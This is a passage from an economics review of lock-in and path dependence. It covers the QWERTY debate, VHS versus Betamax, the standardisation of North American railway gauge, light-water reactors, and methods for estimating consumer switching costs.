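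Galbraith and Kay also defend QWERTY on ergonomic grounds. Typists are generally faster when successive letters fall to different hands. QWERTY splits six of the ten most common English letter pairs between the hands, and it alternates hands throughout four of the five most common three-letter sequences. They found that Dvorak did worse on this test, mainly because of the three-letter sequences. Dvorak put the vowels under the left hand and the main consonants under the right, so a typist uses the same hand for both letters of TH or ND. But fifteen letter combinations are a small sample, and the test does not measure finger travel, which Dvorak's layout reduces. Galbraith and Kay cite a model, based on the time it takes to move between targets, in which Dvorak is slightly more efficient overall.

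### Whether the layout was an accident

In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), Kay examined why Sholes arranged the keys as he did. No known document explains the arrangement, so Kay tried to infer the reason from the machine itself.

Remington's No. 7 typewriter of 1896 held its typebars in a circle. Numbers and punctuation separated some of the letters, but sixteen stood side by side in the order QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. Kay confirmed on a surviving machine that keeping letters at least one typebar apart was enough to deal with the jamming. He then searched the text of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* for every pair of letters that were neighbours in the circle, and did the same for two other layouts fitted to the same mechanism.

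| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in the novel | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | once every 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | once every 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | once every 14 words |

Kay infers that, since some letters had to be neighbours, Sholes followed a rule of choosing ones that rarely appear side by side in English. H and N, for instance, are both common but hardly ever occur together outside names like John.

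Foreign keyboards fit the same rule. The Italian version swaps Z, which is common in Italian, with W, which is almost absent. In a nineteenth-century Italian novel, the four letter pairs affected by this swap would have occurred 3,375 times on an English keyboard and 3 times on the Italian one. Spanish-speaking countries are an exception. They adopted the English layout even though it would have produced 1,330 such occurrences in a Spanish novel, against 1 on the Italian layout. Kay suggests that the market may have been too small to justify a special version and that American exports then made the English layout standard there. That explanation is much closer to David's view of how standards win than to Kay's account of the other countries.

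Kay concludes that QWERTY was near-optimal for its time and would beat Dvorak in any rerun of history. The counts refute the popular belief that the layout was arbitrary or a blunder, but they are weaker support for the idea that QWERTY had to win. Galbraith and Kay found that Sholes could, for example, have exchanged V and J without putting common letter pairs side by side, so the rule allowed other layouts. The counts also don't cover QWERTY's rivals without typebars, which could not jam in this way whatever their layout.

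The inventors' papers do not help much. Galbraith and Kay went through about 600 documents, including letters between Sholes and his partner James Densmore, and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They attribute this to trade secrecy, which is possible, but the inventors may simply have thought the layout unimportant. In 1872 Densmore wrote that the new arrangement made "but little or no difference". The partners were still discussing changes to the keyboard in 1877.

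David and Kay also mean different things by "accident". David himself wrote in 1985 that Sholes arranged the keys to reduce jamming. In David (1999), *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, he defines a historical accident as an event whose causes had nothing to do with the consequences that later observers care about. Such an event need not be irrational or even unpredictable. Sholes solved a jamming problem in the early 1870s, and his solution determined which keys people would use for touch typing more than a decade later. On that definition, QWERTY can be both a clever design and an accident. Galbraith and Kay reply that the inventors also cared about typing speed. The inventors' letters do discuss speed at length, but almost always as a matter of mechanics.

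QWERTY's jamming advantage did not last, either. In 1897 Underwood introduced a machine that let typists see their work. Its typebars were arranged differently, which undid Sholes's spacing, and on machines of this kind Dvorak would have jammed less than QWERTY. Underwood still used QWERTY because, Kay agrees, it was already locked in through the forces that David and Arthur had described. Kay disagrees with David about how the path began and whether it did any harm.

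### David's reply

David has never accepted that the theory depends on the keyboard. He wrote in his 1985 paper that the story was "simply illustrative" and did not establish how much of the world works this way. In 1999 he called the case "heuristically useful rather than proto-typical", since most technologies face more frequent disruption than keyboards or railway gauges do. Lewin finds this hard to reconcile with the opening of the 1985 paper, which cites Cicero's demand that historians tell true stories.

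The 1999 paper was partly an answer to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this test circular. It assumes that someone would already have made money by correcting any market failure, so it could never detect one.

The absence of switching cannot prove the two keyboards equal, but McCloskey's question does bear on the size of the difference. David argues that employers were reluctant to retrain typists because typists could take their new skill to another firm. That would deter a company if the training took a year to pay off, but it would hardly matter if the training paid off in ten days, and a large firm could convert its own machines without waiting for anyone else. So the larger the gain that David's supporters claim, the harder it is to explain the lock-in with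 his mechanisms.

David also objected to the burden of proof placed on critics of markets. Measuring the loss from QWERTY would require modelling an economy that had taken another path, and he asked why only the critics should have to do this. He argued that nobody had shown the loss to be either small or large. He preferred the more modest task of establishing path dependence, which requires a historian to show that several stable paths were available at some point and that the selection among them was not a deliberate choice about the consequences now at issue.

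Those conditions are reasonable for explaining the past. But a government deciding whether to act before a window closes also has to weigh the cost of acting against the size of the loss, and David deliberately leaves the size of the loss out of his programme.

### The missing cost curve

Both sides agree that the choice of keyboard was open for a time. Liebowitz and Margolis use the phrase "window of opportunity." They point out that in the 1880s and 1890s most offices that bought typewriters had no typists yet, and future typists were learning from scratch, so a manufacturer with a better keyboard could have competed. As late as 1923, manufacturers ran placement services that supplied businesses with typists. David dates lock-in to the mid-1890s. Neither side estimated what a change of keyboard would have cost in any of these years.

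The literature contains only partial estimates of the cost of switching from QWERTY. Resoldering a typewriter's keys cost $5 in the 1930s, according to Liebowitz and Margolis. Parkinson repeats a rumour about why the Treasury refused the Navy's request for 2,000 Dvorak machines in the 1940s. Officials supposedly calculated that converting the government's 800,000 typewriters at $25 each would cost $20 million, then doubled the figure in case everything had to be changed back. Computers later cut the cost of conversion to almost nothing, since users can reassign the keys in software. If the cost of converting machines had been the obstacle, the window for switching would have reopened then. Few people switched, as one would expect if retraining is the main obstacle or if the gain is too small to bother with.

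The time needed to retrain one typist seems hardly to have changed. In 1956, 1973 and 1978, typists took around a hundred hours to get back to roughly their old speed. Since growth in the number of typists cannot close a window by itself, the likelier cause of a closing window is the difficulty of getting employers, schools and manufacturers to switch together, and nobody in the dispute estimated what that would cost.

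The benefit of changing keyboards in the 1890s is also unknown. Measuring it would require comparing QWERTY with the other keyboards then on sale. A buyer in 1893 could have chosen the Ideal instead, but neither the Navy nor Strong included it in their trials. Both tested a layout that Dvorak patented some forty years after David's date for lock-in.

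## Standards wars and standards that were later changed

Neither side in the keyboard dispute could give a yearly figure for the cost of changing layouts. Better records exist for other standards. Economists have yearly production figures for each home video recorder format, and American railway companies kept accounts of what they paid to change the width of their track.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in the spring of 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed with VHS in October 1976. Both designs grew out of an earlier Sony machine for schools and other institutions, and they were close in cost and performance. They differed mainly in their cassettes, as JVC's was larger and played for two hours instead of one.

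Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, argue that company strategy decided the contest between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. RCA gave customers 200 of its own recorders in early 1974 and concluded that people needed at least two hours of tape. Sony matched JVC's two hours in March 1977, but with a machine incompatible with its first. By then RCA had asked for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the playing time to four hours within two months. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979, partly because its smaller cassette had little room for extra tape.

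Sony also refused to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. It turned Hitachi away in July 1975, and Hitachi adopted VHS that December. By 1978 the VHS companies had about two-thirds of Japan's capacity for making recorders. Cusumano and colleagues give these production figures, in thousands of machines:

| Year | Betamax | VHS | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
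| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% |

At least three dates are defensible for when the market tipped to VHS. Cusumano and colleagues regard mid-1974 to 1977 as decisive, because the ten largest consumer electronics companies had all chosen a format by the end of that period. VHS overtook Betamax in both annual and cumulative production in 1978. But Betamax production kept growing until 1984 and collapsed only after Zenith, the leading American television brand, switched to VHS that spring.

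An analyst at the end of 1979 would have had trouble seeing any of this. VHS and Betamax had split the market about 60 to 40 for two years, and Betamax production had just risen by 43 per cent, so there looked to be room for two formats. Cusumano and colleagues think Betamax might have survived as a second format if film rental had not taken off.

Arthur attributed VHS's victory entirely to rentals. Shops stocked more films in the more common format, and new buyers then chose the format with more films. This effect was real but came late. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no prerecorded tapes, and as late as 1983 only 8 per cent of owners called them important. Forecasters in 1980 and 1981 typically expected ownership to level off at 15 to 30 per cent of households in the late 1980s, but the United States reached 30 per cent in 1985. Someone who relied on these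 forecasts would therefore have predicted Betamax's defeat too late, even after correctly calculating how many more sales it would take.

Betamax was probably not the better product for most buyers. Sony introduced most new features first, but its rivals usually copied them within months, and neither format kept an advantage in price or picture for long. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that VHS won because it played longer. Puffert describes a later reply in which Liebowitz added that VHS's bigger cassette was a permanent advantage, because for any given playing time the tape could run faster and give a better picture.

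The DVD, rather than Betamax, eventually replaced VHS. Makers of DVD players avoided another format war by agreeing on a common standard at the outset, and households could keep their old recorders when they bought a DVD player. Leaving VHS for DVD was therefore much easier than switching back to Betamax would have been, so an estimate of how hard it would have been to return to Betamax would have been a poor guide to how long VHS would last.

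### Estimating the network effect

The VHS lead could have come from lower prices, better machines or the appeal of the larger network. To separate these, economists model how each buyer weighs a machine's price, features and format. Two VHS machines share a network, so the difference in their sales reflects only their prices and features. Economists compare many such pairs to estimate how much buyers will pay for each feature. They attribute any VHS advantage that remains after adjusting for price and features to the format, then check whether that advantage changed with the number of VHS owners or the number of films available to them.

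Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, applied a model of this general kind, which also covered how producers set prices, to American VCR sales from 1981 to 1988. He found that the network advantage explained at least 70.3 to 86.8 per cent of the log ratio of VHS to Betamax sales, depending on the year.

That figure is a share of the logarithm of relative sales, so the separate effects multiply. If VHS outsold Betamax by four to one, a share of 70.3 per cent would mean that the network alone produced a lead of about 2.7 to one, and price, quality and everything else a lead of 1.5 to one. At 86.8 per cent, the two leads would be 3.3 and 1.2 to one. In either case, VHS would still have been ahead without any network effect, though by much less.

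Park also found that VHS's advantage in the early 1980s came mainly from buyers' expectation that it would have more users later. Estimating in 1981 when the window would close would therefore have required knowing how many users buyers expected VHS to have in 1985.

His data begin when VHS already had about two-thirds of production, so they show how its lead grew but not how it arose. *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* (Ohashi, 2003) uses data that start three years earlier and also finds a significant network effect. In Ohashi's model, Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively early in the competition, so the outcome was still open after both formats were on sale.

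*Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) goes further. Its simulations produced "no irreversible critical mass" in the American market, contrary to the common assumption that a technology becomes unstoppable once it has enough users. Sony could have reversed the tipping with a large enough advantage over its rivals. The advantage it needed depended on the gap in installed machines and on what buyers expected. By the production figures above, that gap grew from about 100,000 machines at the end of 1978 to nearly 38 million at the end of 1984, so the necessary advantage would have risen steeply, though reversal would never have become impossible. Closing-window arguments need this kind of estimate, but this one holds only for a company that owns the losing format and can afford to fight.

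How far to trust these numbers is another matter. Gowrisankaran, Park and Rysman (2014), in *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, set out four problems that the earlier studies had not dealt with systematically:

- **Waiting.** Buyers can put off a purchase until prices fall and more films appear, but most of the earlier studies used models without that choice.
- **Few real observations.** Every player on sale in a given month faces the same number of films. Data on hundreds of models therefore contain much less evidence about the network than their size suggests.
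- **Shared trends.** Sales of players and films both rise as a technology spreads, and would do so even if neither affected the other.
- **Two-way influence.** Studios may release more films because more people are buying players.

Their own study covers DVD players in the United States from 1997 to 2006. They first estimate how attractive it was to buy a player in each month, after allowing for prices and features, and then test whether those monthly values follow the supply of films on disc. Because player sales may also affect the supply of films, they use box office results to isolate the effect of films on sales. Films reached DVD roughly five months after their cinema release, so if player sales rise four to six months after a big box office weekend, the new discs are the likely reason. The method is careful, but it measures only how films affect player sales, and it can't show when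 a rival format lost because there was none. Applying the same corrections to video recorders could raise or lower Park's and Ohashi's figures.

Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, found that in the American market for video game consoles between 1994 and 2002, a low price was effective at winning buyers at first, and a wide choice of games mattered more later. This also complicates a cost curve, because a rival trying to catch up would have needed a price cut in one year and a catalogue of games a few years afterwards, and the two have quite different costs.

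### How North America's railways came to share a gauge

Railways are a better test of reversal, because many of them changed gauge. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert 2000) traces each gauge from its first line. The continent's first railways, built between 1830 and 1832, used four gauges, and engineers usually kept to the gauge they had used before. Later lines nearly always matched their neighbours so that they could exchange traffic.

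Small events therefore affected which gauge a region adopted. Promoters of a railway in Ohio reportedly liked the whistle of a locomotive built for New Jersey's gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. They bought it and laid their track to fit, and most of the state's railways followed. In the South, most pioneering lines had chosen 4 feet 8½ inches, but none grew into a large network. The line from Charleston, built at 5 feet, became the start of a route to the Mississippi, and the region adopted its gauge.

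Puffert built a version of Arthur's model in which each railway's choice depends on its neighbours' gauge instead of the most common one overall. His simulations typically ended with several regional standards and no continental one, and the result depended heavily on the gauge preferences of the earliest railways. A forecaster would have needed to estimate a separate window for each region.

By the mid-1860s North America had nine gauge regions. Puffert's index of standardization is the average share of the continent's track that a train could reach without meeting a different gauge. It rose from 18 per cent in 1865 to 42 in 1870, 65 in 1880 and 90 in 1890. The first big step came in 1865 and 1866, when Canada's Great Western Railway laid a third rail between New York and Michigan so that trains of the 4 feet 8½ inch gauge could cross its territory. Two American railways that wanted the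 link paid much of the cost. Great Western's competitor, the Grand Trunk, then fell behind and began converting its own track in 1872.

In the United States, the Southern railways were the last to change gauge. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how they stopped their trains on the evening of 30 May 1886 and moved one rail three inches inwards on 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The companies had agreed on the change the previous July, and adjusting the locomotives and wagons took months.

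Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, about $31 million in today's money, or roughly $90 a mile. Puffert gives $150 a mile for track and equipment together, which would make the total nearly $2 million. Even for one of the best-documented conversions in history, the higher estimate exceeds the lower by more than half. Other conversions cost far more per mile. The Ohio and Mississippi paid about $1,066 a mile in 1871 for track alone, and one narrow-gauge line paid $7,500 a mile.

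The direction of change explains part of this spread. Narrowing a track mostly meant moving rails on an existing roadbed, while widening a lightly built narrow-gauge line could mean rebuilding the bed as well. Most engineers prefer a broader gauge but expect only a small gain from it. If they are right, the market settled on a slightly worse gauge, and correcting that would require the more expensive kind of conversion.

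The southern 5-foot network more than doubled in length between 1865 and 1885, so the cost of converting it must have grown. But trade with the rest of the country grew too, and every break in gauge meant delay, extra labour and yards full of spare wheels. One southern railway's conversion cost about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had cost it directly in the previous year, so it would have paid for itself in under two years. The benefit of converting had overtaken the cost, which is the opposite of what a closing-window argument predicts.

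In 1832 a writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that the different track gauges would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays", and thought that a law in two or three leading states might be enough to bring about a common width. The writer was right about the delays. Acting in 1832 would have saved half a century of unloading and reloading, but the railroads were still able to adopt a common gauge later.

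Membership of a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, made it easier for most railways in the South to coordinate. Gross argues that the cartel gave them a place to agree on the change and high enough prices to recover the cost. In his freight records for 52 routes from northern ports, the railways' share of traffic on the shorter routes rose from 40 to 56 per cent after the conversion, at the expense of steamships. Total shipments did not grow measurably faster on the routes where the conversion mattered most. The railways gained a good deal, but the cartel did not lower its prices, at least until 1890. An estimate of the benefit of reversal therefore depends on whether it includes the railways, their customers or both.

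Elsewhere the window did close, or nearly closed. Puffert reports in his survey that an estimated cost of $5 billion has kept Spain from converting its gauge, even though integration with the rest of Europe has made the difference in gauge more costly. Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each. Puffert suggests that where different states own the railways, no one can collect enough of the gain to pay for conversion. Track and wheels work the same way in Spain and in Georgia, yet the outcomes differed, so a cost curve for one country cannot simply be applied to another.

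### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the reactor and slows its neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design won for reasons unrelated to its merits as a source of electricity. In Puffert's summary of the argument, the American government wanted to show peaceful uses of nuclear technology quickly during the Cold War, and the light-water submarine reactor was ready to adapt. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan saw sound scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better with equal development.

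The early civilian market gives Cowan some support. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. So the result was not obvious in advance, as contingency requires.

The main objection to Cowan is that gas cooling had a long and serious trial. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes an account by Bupp and Derian of the 15 years that Britain and France spent trying to make gas-graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. Both governments had strong reasons to avoid an American standard. France sold the last gas-graphite reactor, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design. Only the Canadian heavy-water reactor remained as a potential competitor to light water. Defenders of Cowan can answer that the British and French were competing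 with a design that already had a head start. Nobody can settle the point without knowing what equal spending would have achieved.

The scale of government support makes this a strange example of market lock-in. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s. About 40 per cent of the commission's research spending went on power reactors. The government also protected the industry against liability for accidents, a subsidy that may have been worth as much as the commission's whole civilian reactor budget from 1954 to 1972. Arthur's model describes many small buyers whose order of arrival happens to affect the outcome, whereas here a few officials made large choices for political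 reasons and could have been asked to choose differently.

In Cowan's account, light-water reactors had a large head start when a civilian market emerged and were entrenched by the time other designs were ready to enter. The sales record suggests that gas-graphite reactors remained competitors until about 1967. No country has paid to develop them to the same maturity as light-water reactors, so the cost of changing later is unknown.

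### Leaders that lost

Betamax had the whole market in 1975 but a smaller share than VHS three years later. Many early leaders in software also lost their lead. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), compared the market shares of programs with their scores in computer magazines. Microsoft Excel displaced Lotus 1-2-3 as the dominant spreadsheet, and Microsoft Word overtook WordPerfect in word processing. Reviewers had preferred the newcomer in both cases. Where they preferred the incumbent, as with the personal finance program Quicken, Microsoft's rival product failed to displace it. Excel and Word also dominated on the Macintosh years before they did on other machines, which makes it hard to credit their success to Microsoft's control of the operating system.

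These reversals count against the idea that a large base of users protects a weak product indefinitely. They are weaker evidence against lock-in itself, because Lotus and WordPerfect lost their leads while users were moving from the text screens of MS-DOS to Windows and had to buy new programs anyway. A change of operating system is an outside shock that can end lock-in, so a window for spreadsheets that might have looked closed in 1988 was wide open in 1992.

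Gerard Tellis, Eden Yin and Rakesh Niraj used a broader sample in *Does Quality Win?* (2009), covering 19 categories of products and services for personal computers and measuring quality by magazine reviews. Both quality and network effects influenced market share, but leadership changed often, and the changes closely followed changes in which product was best. The first brand to enter a market did not usually dominate it. Network effects tended to strengthen the position of the better product.

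The study by Tellis and his colleagues is the strongest evidence against treating an early lead as a closing window, because its sample includes categories that were not already famous. It has two limits. First, it tracks brands, and a market's leading brand can change while every brand uses the same standard, as the makers of VHS recorders did. Second, it covers personal computer software, which improves quickly and is replaced every few years. Railways and power stations last for decades, so leaders in those industries face far less risk of losing customers at the next purchase.

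### What the cases can date

Historians can date a conversion between standards to the hour from a log, and a change in market leadership to the year from sales records. Tipping is harder to date because it depends on what would have happened without further interference. For video recorders, the defensible dates range from 1977 to 1985. Park's simulations suggest that, with a determined enough sponsor, there may have been no single date.

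The benefit of the alternative that was not chosen is even harder to measure. Ohashi's estimate of what a bolder Sony would have achieved depends on his model correctly predicting how buyers would have behaved. Railways come closest to a direct comparison, since several gauges operated side by side and some regions changed gauge while others did not. There is no such comparison for nuclear power, because nobody developed a gas-graphite industry with a budget like the American one.

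The choice of cases introduces a further error. Suppose that of 100 contests between standards, 10 ended in lasting lock-in and 90 were later reversed. If historians write about five of the lasting ones and three of the others, a reader would conclude that lock-in happens about 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

The literature on standards is probably selective. In 1974 companies had six incompatible home video designs in late stages of development, but most accounts of the contest cover only two. When firms agree on a standard in advance, as they did with the compact disc, there is no contest and little to write about. Minor reversals are left out as well. Before the Civil War, 13 local railways with a combined 320 miles of track changed their gauge after an unexpected chance arose to connect with a larger network. They appear in Puffert's count only because he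 set out to record every line.

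## What switching-cost estimates measure

Economists have used large sets of ordinary purchases, such as supermarket sales records, to estimate what it costs people to switch from one product to another. These data avoid the bias towards famous cases that arises when historians choose which contests to write about. But they show only who stays and who switches, and people may stay either because switching is costly or because they like what they have. This matters for closing-window arguments because rising switching costs can close a window, whereas people who are content have nothing they want to reverse.

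### Habit or taste

Suppose shoppers choose between two brands of margarine, A and B. Half of them buy A on 80 per cent of their trips and the other half on 20 per cent, and nobody's last purchase affects their next. A gets half of all purchases, but 68 per cent of people who have just bought A buy it again, because most of them prefer it. An analyst who assumed all shoppers were alike would conclude that buying A makes people much more likely to buy it again.

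Economists use the term *state dependence* when a past choice itself changes the present one, whatever the person's stable tastes. James Heckman studied the same problem in labour markets. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, either because a spell without work harms their prospects or because some people were always more likely to lose their jobs.

Price changes help to separate taste from the effect of past purchases. Suppose a discount on A leads a B-fan to buy it one week. If only taste matters, their chance of buying A drops back to 20 per cent when the discount ends. If it stays higher, the purchase itself had an effect. Researchers can also shuffle the order of each shopper's purchases and repeat the analysis. Shuffling keeps everybody's tastes but breaks the link between one purchase and the next, so any apparent effect that remains must come from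 taste.

An analyst who ignores state dependence will make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how much people's tastes differ, as Keane (1997) points out in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*. No method separates state dependence from differences in taste without some assumption about how tastes vary, so every switching-cost figure depends partly on that assumption.

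Records also begin partway through a household's buying history, so the first recorded purchase already reflects the household's tastes and earlier purchases. An analyst who treats that purchase as random gets the wrong answer. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular shortcuts for handling this problem can distort the estimated effect of past purchases by as much as a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long. Their method estimates the unknown starting point along with the other quantities.

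### Orange juice and margarine

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, estimated switching costs for refrigerated orange juice and margarine from the scanned purchases of a panel of households. In a simplified version of their model, a shopper gives each brand a score:

score = *q* − *ap* + *k* + a random term

Here *q* is how much the shopper likes the brand, *p* is its price, and *a* is how much the shopper minds paying a dollar more. *k* applies only to the brand they bought last. Dividing *k* by *a* converts the effect of the last purchase into dollars. If *k* is 0.8 and *a* is 2, a rival has to be 40 cents cheaper to offset that effect.

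Dubé and his co-authors needed households that made many purchases and prices that varied a good deal, and they let *q* vary very flexibly between households. They estimated the switching cost at 15 to 60 per cent of the purchase price. On a $3 carton, that is 45 cents to $1.80, which a generous coupon can offset.

In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (2010), the same three economists later found that the pattern survived flexible controls for differences in taste, and that passing tastes, such as a month of wanting low-fat margarine, did not explain it either. One explanation they considered is that buying a brand makes people like it more. If so, the figure gives less support to a closing-window argument, because someone who has come to prefer A would need a discount to go back to B but no longer loses anything by staying with A.

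### Health insurance

Estimated switching costs are much larger where people choose once a year and their earlier choice carries over by default. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied a large firm that had made a major change to the insurance it offered employees. Inertia here means staying with an earlier choice after a better one appears.

Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 employees each, almost identical in age, income and other characteristics. One group joined in a year when the premium for comprehensive insurance had risen, and had to choose a plan. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members had comprehensive insurance as their default when the price rose. The new employees were much less likely to choose it. Since both groups faced the same prices and had similar needs, the difference is good evidence that the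 earlier choice affected the later one.

Handel estimated a model of each person's health risk, dislike of risk and inertia. In a plain-language summary, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (LSE, 2014), he reports that employees gave up an average of $2,032 a year because of inertia.

Few people would pay $2,000 to avoid filling in a form, so much of the $2,032 estimate probably reflects employees who did not look at the new prices or did not realise how much they had changed. Such inertia can be strong but cheap to remove, since the employer could abolish the default and make everybody choose again. Multiplying $2,032 by the number of employees would therefore give a large figure that has little to do with the actual cost of reversal.

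The benefit of reversal is also hard to infer from individual choices, because becoming readier to switch would help people in one market studied and might hurt them in another. In Handel's simulation of a policy that reduced inertia, people picked better plans for themselves, but their choices worsened adverse selection, as the sick gathered in the comprehensive plan and drove up its price. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, a study of California's public insurance exchange, estimated the cost of inertia at 44 per cent of the average premium. Removing inertia again worsened adverse selection, but it also weakened the four insurers that dominated the market. Average premiums fell by 13.2 per cent, and the gain came to $902 per person per year.

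### Shy's shortcut

All this takes detailed records on individuals, which researchers often cannot get. *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs* (Shy, 2002) requires only each brand's price and market share.

Two firms, A and B, have prices *pA* and *pB* and market shares *nA* and *nB*. Leaving A costs each of its customers *sA*. The method calculates what B would gain by cutting its price far enough to win them over.

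1. B now earns *nB* × *pB* for every customer in the market.
2. To attract A's customers, B must charge *sA* less than A does, so its price must fall to *pA* − *sA*. B would then serve everybody and earn *pA* − *sA* for every customer in the market.
3. The price cut gains B nothing as long as *nB* × *pB* is at least *pA* − *sA*.
4. A charges as much as it can without provoking the cut, so the two sides are equal, and *sA* = *pA* − *nB* × *pB*.

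The same reasoning with the firms reversed gives *sB* = *pB* − *nA* × *pA*. If A charges 100 and has 60 per cent of the market, and B charges 90 and has 40 per cent, the cost of leaving A is 100 − 0.4 × 90 = 64 and the cost of leaving B is 90 − 0.6 × 100 = 30.

The calculation is simple because it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the firms sell the same product, that the product costs nothing to make, that all of a firm's customers find it equally hard to leave, and that both firms have set their prices by exactly this reasoning. Relaxing any of these assumptions can change the estimate substantially. If each unit costs 50 to make, the firms care about margins instead of prices, and the estimated switching cost becomes 34 for A's customers and 10 for B's.

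These estimates can also reflect taste. If switching is equally hard in both directions and everyone prefers A by the same amount, the figures of 64 and 30 imply a true switching cost of 47 and a preference for A worth 17. Prices and market shares alone cannot show whether that reading is right or whether A's customers are more tied to their brand.

Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, identifies a problem with Shy's assumption that the cost of leaving is the same for both firms' customers. This assumption implies that the larger firm charges the lower price, but in the example above the larger firm charges more, and Salies notes that this tends to be true in real markets. He revises the theory so that the costs can differ or be negative, because they are net of how much people like the other brand.

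Shy estimated that in 1997 it cost customers of one Finnish bank $464 to move to the smallest bank. Using the same data, Salies estimated the cost of the opposite move at less than $5. Closing an account at one bank and opening one at another cannot be a hundred times harder in one direction, so these estimates must reflect more than the difficulty of switching. The estimated cost of moving to the largest bank was negative, which makes sense only if people wanted to be there. In laboratory pricing experiments, other researchers found only weak support for Shy's prediction about how firms behave, although Salies objects that they had fixed the switching costs in advance and made them equal.

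The formula turns any gain in market share into a higher switching cost, even if leaving is no harder than before. If A's share rises from 60 to 65 per cent while prices stay the same, the estimated cost of leaving A rises by 7 per cent, from 64 to 68.5. Prices and shares are available every year, so the calculation could be repeated annually, but the window would then appear to be closing for every firm that gains share.

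### Keeping the phone number

When a rule lowers switching costs, researchers can compare the market before and after the change. Telephone customers who switched companies once lost their numbers and had to tell everyone the new one, which gave their existing company an advantage unrelated to its service. Number portability rules let customers keep their numbers, which removes that switching cost and leaves most other things unchanged.

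According to Dubé and colleagues, two studies from the mid-2000s, one by Brian Viard and one by Mengze Shi and colleagues, found that the price of telephone service fell after the rule took effect. Companies had evidently been charging more because customers found it hard to leave. The rule also made a choice easier to reverse years after people had made it, so a forecast that the cost of switching could only rise would have been wrong.

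It is harder to estimate how much switching costs fell. Dubé and colleagues give a reason not to treat a bigger fall in price as a sign of a bigger fall in switching costs. A firm whose customers find it hard to leave can charge them more, but it also has more to gain by charging less now to attract new customers who will stay. In the paper's simulated market with two firms, average prices first fell as switching costs rose, then climbed. Even when the switching cost kept the customer loyal 77 per cent of the time, the average price was lower than with no switching cost. When the firms cared only about current profit, prices always rose with switching costs.

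With the switching costs estimated for juice and margarine, the model also predicted lower prices than it did without switching costs. Prices could therefore stay level or even rise after a regulator abolished a large switching cost. This is also a problem for Shy's formula, which assumes that firms consider only current profit. If a firm keeps its price low to win customers, the formula will underestimate its customers' switching costs.

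### The government's computers

The best evidence on a technology that organisations found hard to leave comes from the mainframes (large central computers) that American federal agencies bought in the 1970s. Programs written for one maker's machine usually would not run on another's, so an agency that changed supplier had to convert them.

For *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), Shane Greenstein collected data on more than 550 purchases made between 1972 and 1983 and estimated how an office's existing equipment affected its choice among the five largest makers. As expected, offices tended to buy again from the maker they already had.

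About 90 per cent of IBM's private customers stayed with it, against 60 to 80 per cent for other makers, but federal offices with IBM machines were unusually likely to leave. Many people blamed politics, because the congressman who oversaw computer purchasing reportedly favoured IBM's competitors. Greenstein found another explanation in the machines' compatibility. Some offices had computers from IBM's old 1400 series, which had few compatible successors. Others had the newer 360 and 370 series, which they could replace without converting everything. Offices with the newer machines chose IBM again about as often as other makers' customers stayed with those makers. Offices with only the older machines were about as likely to choose IBM as if they had never used it.

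This comparison is a clever way around the problem of taste, because both groups had dealt with IBM and knew its salesmen and engineers, but only one could upgrade without rewriting its programs. It isn't perfect, since offices with newer machines may also have had needs that IBM served better. Greenstein wrote that the degree of lock-in "can never truly be identified" from purchases, because economic causes, institutional causes and chance all produce the same pattern.

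Greenstein also found that an office with a maker's system on site was more likely to buy from that maker again, but how much the office had invested in the system made little consistent difference. He suggests that most of the switching cost may be a one-off, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. Such a cost is high from the first day and then stops growing, so it may be enough to keep an office with its maker, but it doesn't give the office a reason to switch sooner.

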